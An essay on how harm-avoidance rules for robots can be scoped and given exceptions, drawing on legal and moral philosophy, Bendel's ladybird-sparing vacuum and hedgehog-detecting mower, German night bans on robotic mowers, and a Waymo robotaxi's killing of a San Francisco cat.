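# Telling robots to spare living creatures, and when that rule must give way

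## What the rule "spare living creatures" leaves undecided

A harm-avoidance rule is an instruction not to injure some class of beings. Designers and lawmakers write such rules for machines that move by themselves among people and animals, such as robot vacuum cleaners, delivery robots, care robots and self-driving cars. They usually write them first in ordinary language, for example "living creatures must be spared collision". People can follow such a rule without much trouble because they know roughly what it covers and when it would be silly to insist on it. A machine has only what its builders have put into it, so somebody has to work out the rule's scope and exceptions in advance.

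Suppose a delivery robot the size of a suitcase is rolling at walking pace down the corridor of a block of flats. If an ant crosses its path, hardly anyone would want the robot to stop, and its cameras would probably not tell the ant from a speck of dirt. If a cat is lying in the way, most people would want the robot to slow down and steer round it, or wait a while and perhaps edge forward if the cat doesn't move. If a child runs out of a doorway, the robot should brake as hard as it can, and if it cannot stop in time, it should scrape along the wall and wreck the parcel rather than touch the child. The rule "spare living creatures" applies to all three in the same words, so the differences between these responses come from the people who read it.

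The rule "spare living creatures" doesn't specify which creatures count, what counts as sparing them, how certain the robot must be that it has identified one, or what may take priority over the rule.

### Which creatures, and what sparing them means

Philosophers say a being has moral standing if what happens to it matters for its own sake. One widely held criterion is sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. People and cats clearly have it. The evidence for ants is disputed, so a robot builder who uses this test can't be sure whether ants count. If ants feel nothing, running one over is no worse than running over a leaf. If they feel even a little, every trip across a garden kills creatures that count, and the builder must either accept those deaths or keep the robot off the grass. The test also doesn't settle how much effort a robot should make to spare each creature.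 A cat and a child can both have moral standing while the child has a claim to far more effort.

A builder may have good practical reasons to use size or ownership as a substitute for "living creature", but the resulting rule protects large objects or property, and covers living creatures only when they happen to be large or owned. Sensors can measure size, and it bears on what the machine can detect and what could damage it or throw its passengers about. However, a kitten may fall below a height threshold that a bag of rubbish clears. Ownership protects a person's interest in keeping what belongs to them, so an ownership test protects a parked bicycle but not a stray cat, even though the stray feels an impact just as a pet does.

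It is also unclear what "spare" means. If it means avoiding all contact, the robot must not nudge a cat with a soft bumper, even though the nudge would do no harm. If it means avoiding injury, the nudge is allowed, but someone has to decide what counts as injury and how far the robot must consider indirect effects. For example, a frightened cat may bolt into the road, or a passenger may hit the seat in front when a vehicle brakes to avoid an animal.

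Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing, but it doesn't say how to weigh one harm against another. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014) applied the law literally to a car. Braking suddenly to avoid a collision would break the First Law because it gives the occupants whiplash. The car might not even shift into gear, since entering traffic carries some risk of hurting someone. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a rescue robot that interrupts an emergency tracheostomy, in which a bystander cuts open a victim's windpipe so that the victim can breathe. Whiplash and cuts are harms, as the literal reading assumes, but a human reader would also consider the larger harm that the braking or the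 surgery prevents.

### From sensor to motor

Understanding the questions of certainty and priority requires knowing how a robot turns what it senses into action. Cameras, laser scanners and bump switches record the surroundings as streams of numbers. Perception software groups those numbers into objects, and a component called the classifier assigns each object to a category such as person, dog or debris, usually with a confidence score. Other software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner compares possible paths and picks one, and the controller converts that path into commands to the motors and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

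Engineers can build a harm-avoidance rule in at several of these points. One is the choice of the classifier's categories, since no later instruction about cats can take effect if cats have no category. Another is the confidence at which the robot acts, which should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the classifier gives a dark shape on the floor a 60 per cent chance of being a cat, 38 per cent of being a jumper and 2 per cent of being a crawling baby. The 2 per cent chance of running into a baby is reason enough to stop, even though the shape is more likely to be a cat. But if the thresholds were very low for everything, the robot would keep stopping for laundry. At the far end of the path, engineers can wire a bump switch to cut the motor on any contact. The switch works without categories, but only after the robot has touched something.

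In the planner, a rule can be a hard constraint, which the controller may not violate whatever the benefit. It can also be a penalty, a number the controller is designed to keep low but may trade against other numbers, such as minutes of delay.

Goodall gives what he calls a primitive version of the cost approach. For each path, multiply the severity of every possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results:

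f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

Here X is the set of outcomes that a path could lead to, x is one of them, s(x) is its severity and P(x | X) is its probability if the vehicle takes that path. His example is a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which is a moderate crash. It can also try to squeeze past, which ends well if the bus corrects its course and in a severe crash if it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe crash has a severity of 10, a moderate one has a severity of 5, and the bus has a one in ten chance of correcting its course. Leaving the bridge then scores 10, squeezing past 9 and the head-on crash 5, so the car hits the bus. Squeezing past has the lowest score only if the bus has a better than even chance of correcting its course.

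Goodall points out that s is the difficult moral part, because it has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale. With a cat on the bridge, it would need a number for the cat too, and enough of some other harm could outweigh any such number. If hitting a cat carries a penalty of 50 and each minute of delay a penalty of 1, the planner will hit the cat to save an hour.

A hard constraint blocks that trade, but it doesn't help when every available path crosses the limit. The roboticists Fraichard and Asama, whose work Goodall draws on, call this an inevitable collision state, in which the robot will eventually hit something whatever it does. A car is in one when it is boxed in at a red light and an inattentive truck driver is coming up behind. A constraint that only forbids collisions rules out every option equally, so the planner has no basis for choosing the mildest crash and engineers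 need a fallback method.

### Exceptions and overrides

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped, and the cat is lying across the only way through. Nearly everyone would let the robot push past. This could be described as either an exception to the rule or an override. An exception, which philosophers also call a defeater, is a stated circumstance in which a rule does not apply or requires something else. An override is acting against a rule that still applies, because something more important is at stake.

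In *Moral Principles*, the philosopher Aleks Knoks uses one example to model both overrides and exceptions in formal logic. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you find a child drowning in a shallow pond. If we treat "if you promised to dine, you ought to dine" and "if a child is drowning, you ought to save the child" as plain rules of inference, both conclusions follow. Since you cannot do both, the conclusions contradict each other, and from a contradiction every conclusion follows, including absurd ones. In the override model, each rule only counts in favour of an action, with a certain weight. Both rules apply, but the rescue outweighs the promise, so you ought to save the child. In the exception model, the promise rule contains an "unless a child needs help" clause, so it does not apply, and the verdict is the same. Knoks proves more generally that the override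 model is equivalent to a fragment of the exception model.

The choice between exceptions and overrides still matters to someone building a robot. In the exception model, whenever two rules can conflict, one of them must name the other's trigger in its "unless" clause. Ten rules with different triggers, all in conflict with one another, need 45 such entries. A single ranking of the ten would be far shorter, but it would work only if the same order held in every situation, which Knoks does not assume. Exceptions are easier to check, because an engineer can read a rule and see at once when it gives way. The choice also affects how the robot should treat the cat. If the rule is overridden, it still gives the robot a reason to push the cat aside as gently as the emergency allows, whereas if an exception applies, the rule gives no further reason to be careful. Engineers have used both approaches,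 with "unless" clauses in the rules for care robots and ranked rulebooks for self-driving cars.

### Words and purposes

Lawyers faced the problem of a rule's scope long before robot builders did. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, without which people could not communicate, and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. Nobody has already sorted those cases, so "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". Hart's classifier was a person, typically a judge. For a robot, it is whoever drew up the categories and labelled the training images, probably long before the robot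 encountered the cat.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how ordinary words leave some cases undecided however carefully a rule is worded. The term goes back to Friedrich Waismann, who, as Thornton notes in *Closing In on Open Texture*, thought all language necessarily had it. Hart added that rules also leave cases undecided because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully settled what they want. For example, someone who bans vehicles for the sake of quiet has chosen quiet over cars, but has not yet chosen between quiet and a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

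A strict definition does not solve this problem. If the rule defines a vehicle as something that runs on land, carries a person and moves under its own power, the ban covers the toy car but not the bicycle, whatever the park is for. A classifier with a fixed list of categories has the same defect. If the list is "person, dog, cat, debris", the classifier will probably label a hedgehog as debris.

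Hart still saw a use for rules. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* contrasts two legal techniques. The law can flatly forbid killing people because very little outweighs a life, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. For careless injury it uses a variable standard, reasonable care, because the burden of precautions varies so much. Stopping to look and listen is a tiny burden for most drivers, but a serious one for a driver with someone bleeding to death in the car. Similarly, in the corridor example, a flat rule with a short list of exceptions looks workable for the child, but for the cat people seem to want something closer to reasonable care, which is much harder to write out beforehand.

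Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a famous exchange, denied that words alone supply even the core. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked whether the ban covers a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. He also imagined a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has brought a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was sleeping, yet a judge who knows what the rule is for might well release him and fine the other man, and Fuller did not think this would betray the law. The park ban seems easy to apply to an ordinary car because its purpose is obvious.

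Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, replies that these examples work only because words have meaning apart from a rule's purpose. The memorial is a puzzle because a truck is a vehicle, whereas nobody would ask whether the ban covers a bed of poppies. The examples do show that following the plain words sometimes gives a bad result. In an old legal hypothetical, for instance, a surgeon who performs an emergency operation in the street breaks a law against drawing blood there. Such results are a reason to allow exceptions and overrides, but they don't change the core meaning of the words.

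Having a robot work from purposes is also risky. Szabo and Modgil accept that an ambulance should drive into the park to fetch an injured person, despite the sign at the gate. Their harder case is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can fight only one of two fires, one in a room with an unconscious patient and the other in a room with a stock of scarce insulin. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, works out that the insulin would save more lives, and leaves the patient. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon. A simple rule to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger would have sent the robot to the patient. Szabo and Modgil conclude that robots should rely less on rules in novel situations and less on calculated consequences when time, computing power or information is short.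 But a sudden emergency is often both novel and rushed, and then their advice is to rely less on both.

### Weighing duties, and whether the exceptions ever end

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of how one duty can override another in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930). A prima facie duty binds unless it conflicts with a weightier one. His list includes duties to keep promises, repair wrongs, show gratitude, be just, do good to others and improve oneself. He lists the duty not to injure others separately from the duty to do good and thinks it is more stringent. For example, he holds that we should generally not kill one person to keep another alive.

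Ross defended this against two simpler theories. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises, never give way to duties such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce the most good. In a planner, Kant's view would roughly be a set of hard constraints, and Moore's a single sum of costs. Ross's view matches neither, because he holds that a promise normally comes before doing good and gives way only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. Even then, he says, we "do not for a moment cease to recognize" the duty to keep it.

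Ross concedes that he never explains how to weigh duties against each other. He holds that no principle leads from the duties that apply to a verdict on the particular act, and he compares the verdict to judging how beautiful a poem is on the whole. He thought it more important for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. A person can decide without such a principle, but a robot's planner needs numbers or a ranking, so a programmer who starts from Ross has to add a method of weighing that Ross did not provide.

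Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts the principles themselves. His particularism, as a Harvard seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), puts it, holds that there are no "substantial, finite, exceptionless moral principles". Chappell's *Ethics without Principles* (2005), a review of Dancy's book of the same name, warns against reducing this to the platitude that details matter. The main argument for particularism is holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it or a reason to keep quiet. Similarly, the fact that a robot would bump into a child is usually a strong reason against a path, but if a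 shelf is about to fall, the bump may save the child. If any consideration can reverse like this, exceptions can have their own exceptions, and no finite list of them is sure to be complete. Goodall reaches a similar view from engineering, since vehicles keep meeting freak accidents and new road designs however many rules are added.

Holism alone does not prove that the list is endless. A principle can name the circumstances in which a consideration counts the other way, and there may be few of them. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects, more practically, that people trust one another partly because they know which principles others hold, and that particularists would be hard to predict. This objection seems stronger for machines. Someone who steps out in front of a robot needs to know that it will stop, and a regulator can test a stated rule far more easily than a general capacity for judgement.

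By then, Henry Richardson had proposed a way to keep principles without listing every exception at the start. In a 1990 article on specifying norms, he suggested narrowing a general norm step by step, adding details of who, what, where, when and how, so that anyone who follows the narrower norm still follows the original. He judged a specification by how well it fits with the other norms one accepts. "Spare living creatures" might become "indoors, a delivery robot stops for any person and goes round any cat or dog". After the defibrillator case, the designers could add that a robot on an emergency errand may move an animal aside with its soft bumper, at a speed that does not injure it. Each version is provisional, so designers can add a case they did not foresee, such as a hedgehog, when it first arises, although that first animal may be harmed.

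Critics answer that several specifications can fit equally well, and that choosing between them requires the weighing Richardson hoped to avoid, only earlier and where others don't see it. A manufacturer that wants fast deliveries could narrow "spare" to "do not kill" and find that this fits its other commitments. The test of fit does not obviously rule this out. Still, the specification would exist in writing before the robot reached the corridor, and the people who live there could object to it.

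## Household robots and small animals

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up whatever fits through its opening, including beetles and spiders. In 2014 Oliver Bendel of the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland designed one that would stop for ladybirds. He works in machine ethics, the study of how to build moral rules into machines. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) treats the robot as an easy case because it only has to sort animals. A self-driving car might have to compare one person with another, which Bendel considers a practical and moral problem.

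### LADYBIRD's decision tree

A decision tree is a branching set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or an action. LADYBIRD's tree starts with the robot vacuuming. The robot checks whether something is in its path and, if so, whether it is an animal. If it isn't, the tree continues with other considerations. If it is, the robot estimates the animal's size. A cat is no problem because it is too big for the suction to harm, but a ladybird would end up in the dust container, so the robot has to stop.

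Size is a sensible test here because suction only threatens animals that fit through the opening. The threshold makes sense only for this machine, and a lawn mower would need a different one. Medium-sized animals are harder to classify. Bendel wants the robot to stop also for snakes and lizards that have escaped from a terrarium and may be too badly hurt to get away, and to tell the user if necessary. But a snake can be much longer than the opening and still have a tail that fits into it, so a test of overall size alone could be wrong.

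Bendel calls the tree "annotated" because its nodes carry numbered comments that justify the branches. Some of the reasons are moral, and others concern cost or safe operation. Developers can use the comments to defend their choices, and a manufacturer can print them in the manual. Bendel told Digital Trends that the method makes moral assumptions explicit. This is an advantage over a trained model whose priorities nobody has written down, because buyers can see which assumptions they disagree with.

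The comments in the decision tree explain its branches to people, but the robot follows the branches whether or not the reasons behind them still hold. One of Bendel's reasons for sparing ladybirds is that they eat aphids, and he accepts that people sometimes have to act against a plague of useful insects. In a plague, the robot would keep stopping for every ladybird until somebody changed the tree.

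Stopping also leaves the floor dirty, and a ladybird may not leave for some time. Bendel suggests the robot could try to scare the animal off, which works with some species. It could also collect ladybirds in a separate container for the owner to release outdoors. This would let it carry on cleaning, but it might injure the insects as it picked them up.

### Recognising a ladybird

All of this depends on the robot recognising a ladybird, and Bendel proposes combining several methods to do so. Colour sensors detect the red or yellow of the wing cases, and pattern recognition measures the size and spacing of the spots. Image recognition, which wildlife apps already use, then identifies the whole animal, because a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted, and the robot should usually clear that away. Checking the whole object also helps the robot avoid bothering cats and dogs for no reason.

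How well this works depends on how the builder combines the results. Suppose each of the three methods recognises 90 per cent of ladybirds and mistakes 10 per cent of spotted crumbs for ladybirds, and their errors are unrelated. If the robot stops only when all three detect a ladybird, it stops for about 73 per cent of ladybirds and one crumb in a thousand. If it stops when any one of them does, it stops for 99.9 per cent of ladybirds but also for 27 per cent of crumbs, which would seriously slow its cleaning. Real errors are probably related, because a dim room or a dusty lens affects all three methods at once, so the gain from combining them would be smaller.

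Colour and spots are also little help in detecting other species. Bendel would like the robot to spare caterpillars and slow beetles that wander in from the garden, but it would have to rely on image recognition alone to detect a plain brown beetle on a brown floor. Each kind of animal the builder adds to the rule needs its own means of detection.

Bendel's university advertised a student project on LADYBIRD in January 2017, and Bendel's *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (2019) describes the result. Three students of business information systems built a small mobile robot from ready-made modules, adapted the decision tree and wrote its rules in Java. The robot could recognise ladybirds "or similar objects" and interrupted its work when one was present. The prototype shows that a cheap machine can follow the rule once something that looks like a ladybird is in view. It is weaker evidence that a commercial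 vacuum cleaner could find a real ladybird under a sofa.

### Is the owner's morality enough?

Some people use a vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders, woodlice or flies. Bendel would let LADYBIRD make an exception for these animals, although he admits this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. He thinks not everybody has to share the moral assumptions built into the robot, because manufacturers can sell different models and adapt them to the customer. *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* adds two ways for owners to adapt the robot themselves, a "kill button" for particular animals and a menu for adjusting its morality.

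Bendel concludes that in many situations in the house and garden, only the morality of the residents and owners counts. He is answering the common criticism that moral machines need a global ethics, and that attempts to build them will fail because there isn't one. In his view, the robot does what its owner would have done, and customers choose among models as they choose fair trade or organic goods.

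This argument is fairly persuasive for a spider in a flat where one person lives. The owner could have removed the spider with a hand-held vacuum cleaner, so the robot gives them no new power. Waiting for everyone to agree about spiders would also mean never building the robot. People disagree even about ladybirds. An audience member at one of Bendel's events called them little monsters that overrun the world, and Bendel concedes that some species do threaten plants and other animals.

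However, the argument shows only that a manufacturer can build the robot without general agreement, not that the owner's choice is right. If spiders can suffer, they suffer just as much in a home where the owner has switched off their protection. Anyone who thinks that animals matter for their own sake will therefore think the menu records what the owner is willing to do without justifying it.

The comparison with fair trade also overlooks legal limits on choice. Shoppers choose among goods that can legally be sold, and the law also restricts how people treat animals. Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that in the Swiss canton of Bern, nobody may cause an animal unjustified pain, suffering or harm, and injuring or killing a protected species such as the hedgehog is an offence. Owners can't opt out of these rules by changing a robot's settings. Households also often have more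 than one resident, and an animal that one resident considers vermin may be another's escaped pet. If owners never open the settings menu, the manufacturer's choice applies.

Bendel explicitly extends his claim to gardens, where it is weakest. Hedgehogs walk many kilometres a night in search of food, crossing parks, roads and private gardens, according to *AV Igelschutz* (2026), a hedgehog protection order from the Bavarian city of Erlangen. If nine of the ten households on a street buy a mower that stops for hedgehogs, a hedgehog can still be hurt in the tenth garden. Its safety depends on the least careful owner, so the other nine have a reason to want a common rule.

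### Mowers and hedgehogs

Robotic lawn mowers work alone and almost silently, so many owners run them at night, when hedgehogs are feeding. A threatened hedgehog rolls up instead of running away, which protects it from many predators but leaves it in the path of the blades.

Bendel's group also built a prototype mower in 2019–20 that interrupts its work when it recognises a hedgehog (Bendel, Graf and Bollier, 2023, *The HAPPY HEDGEHOG Project*). According to Robophilosophy's *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, a thermal camera detects warm objects, and image recognition software then analyses them more closely. A lamp on top of the mower helps at night. After the team trained the software on hundreds of photographs, it could identify a hedgehog "quite accurately".

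The heat check means the mower doesn't have to inspect every leaf, but it also limits which animals the mower can protect. Frogs and toads are roughly as warm as their surroundings, so a thermal camera will tend to miss them. A hedgehog is warm enough to detect on a cool night, but it may be hard to pick out on a lawn that has been in the sun all afternoon.

Mowers on the market were far less capable than the prototype. In 2021 the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues published a test in which they ran 18 robotic mowers into dead hedgehogs. According to the study's summary, which Robophilosophy reproduces, no model could detect a carcass without touching it, and none detected dead hedgehogs young enough to still depend on their mothers at all. Some mowers did extensive damage, while others consistently did none.

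All 18 mowers would thus fail a rule against contact, but some would pass a rule against injury, at least with the larger animals, without recognising anything. A mower that turns away at a light touch, or whose blades are well out of reach, can perhaps protect an animal that its software has no category for. The youngest hedgehogs are difficult for this approach too, because a mower that does not detect them at all will not turn away.

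Using dead animals let the researchers test collisions without hurting anything, but a carcass doesn't roll up, walk off or give off body heat. The test is therefore better evidence about bumpers and blades than about how a live encounter would go. It would also put a mower like HAPPY HEDGEHOG, which checks for warmth first, at a disadvantage unless the testers heated the carcass.

Data on live hedgehogs come mainly from rescue centres. Anne Berger of the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research in Berlin published a collection of German cases of cut injuries in 2024. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion by Green members of the German parliament, cites the institute's figures of 370 hedgehogs with cuts between June 2022 and September 2023, of which 47 per cent, or about 174, died. The motion also cites around 400 injured and up to 40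 dead hedgehogs in Leipzig in 2024. Leipzig's total for one year is higher than the institute's count for the whole country over a longer period, so either the institute's count is far from complete or the two counts include different injuries.

You can't always tell from a hedgehog's wounds which machine caused them. The Erlangen order lists facial wounds and mutilated limbs among the injuries from robotic mowers, and it gives much the same list for strimmers, which people use under hedges where hedgehogs sleep. Rasmussen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had rigorously quantified the mowers' share. However, the true number of victims could be much higher than the rescue centres' figures, because injured hedgehogs usually crawl away and hide, and other animals often eat the dead ones. A lack of reports from a particular town is therefore weak evidence that its hedgehogs are safe.

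### Banning mowers at night

Some German cities have responded by banning robotic mowers at night, which doesn't require the mowers to recognise animals. Since October 2024, Cologne has banned them from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise. Mainz adopted the same hours in April 2025 and reminded residents of them a year later in *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026). In June 2026 Braunschweig's council asked its conservation authority for a similar order, as the city's *Einführung eines Nachtfahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz des Europäischen Igels* (2026) records. Munich pointed residents to a little-known noise rule that already kept robotic mowers off lawns between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. so that people could sleep, and that incidentally protects hedgehogs.

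A night-time ban on robot mowers can cover any number of species without extra technical work. Cottbus's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot des nächtlichen Betriebes von Mährobotern im Stadtgebiet Cottbus/Chóśebuz* (2026) protects all small animals that live on the ground. Oberhausen goes further and names invertebrates along with hedgehogs, amphibians and reptiles. The cities only had to include these animals in the text of their bans, whereas LADYBIRD's builders would have needed a way of recognising each kind. However, a night ban does not protect beetles that are active during the day.

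Fixed hours can match daylight poorly. Erlangen bans robotic mowing from 7 p.m. to 8 a.m., partly to protect nursing animals, which are active for longer. These times are easy to remember and check. But in June the sun sets there after nine, so the rule forbids two hours of daylight mowing. By mid-October it sets well before seven, and a mower can legally work through dusk. Cologne's hours follow the sun and avoid both problems, but the owner or the mower's software has to adjust the timer through the year.

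Everyone in this debate agrees that hurting hedgehogs is wrong, but they disagree about whether the authorities should act before an animal is injured. German conservation law already forbids people to injure or kill hedgehogs, and Erlangen's order warns of fines of up to 50,000 euros. Tierwelt reports that the government of the canton of Bern opposed a night ban in November 2026 because existing law punishes people for actually harming an animal, whereas a ban would punish behaviour that is only potentially dangerous. The government also argued that the authorities lack the staff to enforce a ban. It would rather inform people about the danger and encourage natural gardens, because it thinks that hedgehogs suffer mainly from a lack of such gardens. The cantonal parliament has the final say.

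Erlangen had considered the same alternative and rejected it. An order that applied only after someone had proved an injury would come too late for the animal, and proof is rare when injured animals hide or disappear. Erlangen's argument seems stronger, because an official who wants to punish harm has to find an injured hedgehog and connect it to a particular mower, while a neighbour can see a mower running at midnight. Bern's point about staff applies to both approaches, and probably more to Bern's.

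There is little evidence yet on how well the bans work. The city of Karlsruhe's *Sachstand Allgemeinverfügung zum Schutz von Igeln und anderen nachtaktiven Kleintieren vor Mährobotern* (2026) says that Cologne, when asked, had received no reports of violations. Owners may be obeying the ban there, or nobody may be checking. Karlsruhe had received no complaints about night mowing and no reports of injured hedgehogs. In May 2026 it decided not to pursue a ban for the time being, citing limited staff. It added that a ban would only spell out what the law already forbids. That is true, but a ban would give owners specific hours to follow, which the general prohibition on injuring wildlife does not.

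### When a mower may run at night

A blanket ban stops some mowing that could not hurt any animal. Cottbus accepts this and lists no exceptions, arguing in its order that owners lose little because they can still mow all day. Erlangen exempts courtyards completely enclosed by buildings if hedgehogs and other small vertebrates can't get in. It also exempts lawns on roofs, unless the roof is level with the ground, as on an underground car park. Both exemptions fit the purpose of the ban because they cover lawns that hedgehogs can't reach.

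Erlangen must also grant an exception to anyone who can show, credibly and verifiably, that their mower poses no danger to hedgehogs and other small vertebrates in the particular case. Bremen's environment senator offers much the same exception in the *Allgemeinverfügung bezüglich des nächtlichen Betriebsverbotes von Mährobotern* (2025). Both orders also have a separate override, which lets the authority permit night mowing that does endanger animals if an overriding public interest requires it, or if the ban would be an unreasonable burden in a particular case and the permission is compatible with conservation.

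The exception for harmless mowers has had little practical use so far, because there is no accepted way to prove that a mower is harmless. When the city of Karlsruhe was considering a ban, it looked at a similar exception for machines that demonstrably cause vertebrates no pain, suffering or harm. It specified that an instant and supposedly painless death would count as harm. The city noted that no standards for such machines existed but wanted to leave room for innovation.

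Even if everybody obeys it, a night-mowing ban doesn't protect every hedgehog. Some are out by day, and others sleep in the long grass at the edge of the lawn, where a mower may reach them. The ban may increase this daytime danger, because owners who used to mow at night will mow by day instead. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 dangerous encounters between mowers and hedgehogs happen at night. The ban would prevent those 90, while a mower that recognises hedgehogs four times out of five, by day or night, would prevent 80. Together they would prevent 98, or somewhat fewer if the ban adds daytime encounters.

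### Standards and software

The international safety standard for robotic mowers, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017), was written with people in mind. It leaves out environmental aspects apart from noise. The 2017 edition introduced a test with a probe that represents the foot of a standing child. A young hedgehog is lower and lighter than a child's leg, so a mower that passes this test could still run over the animal.

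Several groups in Germany are working on a test of how safe robot mowers are for hedgehogs. Ebner and colleagues want one that checks whether a mower detects hedgehogs of every age on different kinds of ground, drives safely around them, and stops at once if contact is likely. The Leibniz Institute has called for compulsory tests across Europe, similar to crash tests for cars, and has been developing a hedgehog dummy with technical experts from the computer magazine *c't*. A conservation group in Bavaria leads a related project with federal funding, and according to the motion, the groundwork should be ready by 2027.

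The design of the dummy will affect which mowers pass. If it has no body heat, a thermal camera won't find it. If it only comes rolled up, the test won't show what happens to a hedgehog that is stretched out and feeding, with its legs and face exposed. And if manufacturers know what the dummy looks like, they can train their software to recognise the dummy rather than hedgehogs. Testers could reduce that risk by varying its size, posture and surroundings.

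Mowers have improved. The motion describes a German test from 2025 in which five models still failed to avoid hedgehogs reliably, but it also says that newer models do much better, especially those that combine cameras with laser sensors. TechRadar's *This new robot lawn mower comes with its own infrared hedgehog-spotter* describes a mower with infrared detection. Some manufacturers also now keep their mowers parked at night by default. Owners can usually change this setting, so it mainly helps when they have never thought about hedgehogs, which may well be true of most owners.

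Pressure for a national rule has grown. The previous German government drafted a ban on mowing non-commercial lawns at dusk and in the dark, but its successor had not taken it up by May 2026. The association of German cities called for a federal ban in January 2026. In April, the German Animal Welfare Federation and eleven other organisations sent the agriculture minister an open letter, the *Offener Verbändebrief* (2026), asking for a federal ban from an hour before sunset to an hour after sunrise.

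The Green motion of May 2026 would take the decision away from owners altogether, the opposite of Bendel's moral menu. The Greens argue that towns can't check what happens in private gardens at night, and that a software lock would be more reliable and need less bureaucracy. From 2027 manufacturers would have to build new mowers that cannot run at night, whatever the user's settings. By 2030 they would also need a certificate from the hedgehog test before they could sell a mower. The motion makes one exception, for sports clubs' pitches, and gives no reason for it, though clubs presumably need their grass during the day. A hedgehog is in as much danger on a football pitch as in a garden, so the exception puts the clubs' interest first.

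Manufacturers would have until March 2027 to send a free update to mowers already in use that run from an app or have both a light sensor and an internet or mobile connection. Older and simpler mowers can't receive the update, so their owners would still have to set the timer themselves.

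## Robotaxis that hit pets

A robot vacuum cleaner can stop for a ladybird without endangering anyone, but a car that brakes hard for a cat may hurt its passengers or be hit from behind. Its builders therefore have to decide how much risk to people they will accept to spare an animal. Driverless taxis have already hit several pets. In the best-documented case, a car pulling away from the kerb killed a cat, when waiting a little longer would have put nobody at risk.

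### The death of KitKat

KitKat was a tabby who lived at Randa's Market, a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco, and often visited the bars nearby. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless car ran over him outside the shop, and he died soon afterwards at an emergency clinic. The car belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Three days later Waymo confirmed that its car had killed KitKat. It said the car had stopped to pick up passengers and "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But two witnesses who had just left a bar told Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, that KitKat sat directly in front of the car for about seven seconds and then walked underneath it. He was heading for the pavement when the car pulled away and its right rear tyre ran over the back of his body.

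In December the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, released footage from a security camera above his door. KitKat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before it drove off, according to Mission Local (2025). A woman crouched beside the tyre and tried to get him out. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) identifies her as Meg Brigman, who had petted him at a bar 20 minutes earlier. KitKat retreated towards the back of the car. She stepped away, and the car left within seconds.

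The footage supports the witnesses. KitKat may well have moved quickly at the end, but he had already been under the car for some time. Waymo's spokeswoman, Katherine Barna, told the New York Times that the company had watched the car's own video shortly after the death, and her description matched the shop's footage. She said Waymo had left the pedestrian, Brigman, out of its first statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame for KitKat fleeing to the back of the car. That doesn't explain why the statement said the cat darted under a car that was already leaving.

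The difference affects how to prevent the next death. If a cat runs under a moving car at the last moment, the car would have to react faster, and sometimes no reaction is fast enough. But a stationary car that has had a cat under it for 25 seconds has plenty of time and only has to stay where it is.

### Creatures that vanish from view

Barna confirmed that Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath. She said the cars are designed to have no blind spots around them but can't see the road beneath them, and that human drivers can't either. Experts told Mission Local (2025) that robotaxi companies don't put sensors there because they would quickly get too dirty to work.

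Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, thinks the more serious defect is in the software. She says robotaxis lack anything like object permanence, the understanding young children develop that things still exist when out of sight. In her view, the car almost certainly detected KitKat in front of it, then lost track of him when he went underneath. A human driver who had seen him go under would have known he was still there and could have checked.

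Cummings was speaking from outside Waymo, which has not published the car's records, so her account of what the software did is an informed inference. Her claim that these vehicles "don't have a memory" is probably too broad. Tracking software can keep an estimate of where a hidden object is, such as a pedestrian passing behind a parked van. The important questions are how long it keeps that estimate, and whether it does so for small animals and for the space under the car.

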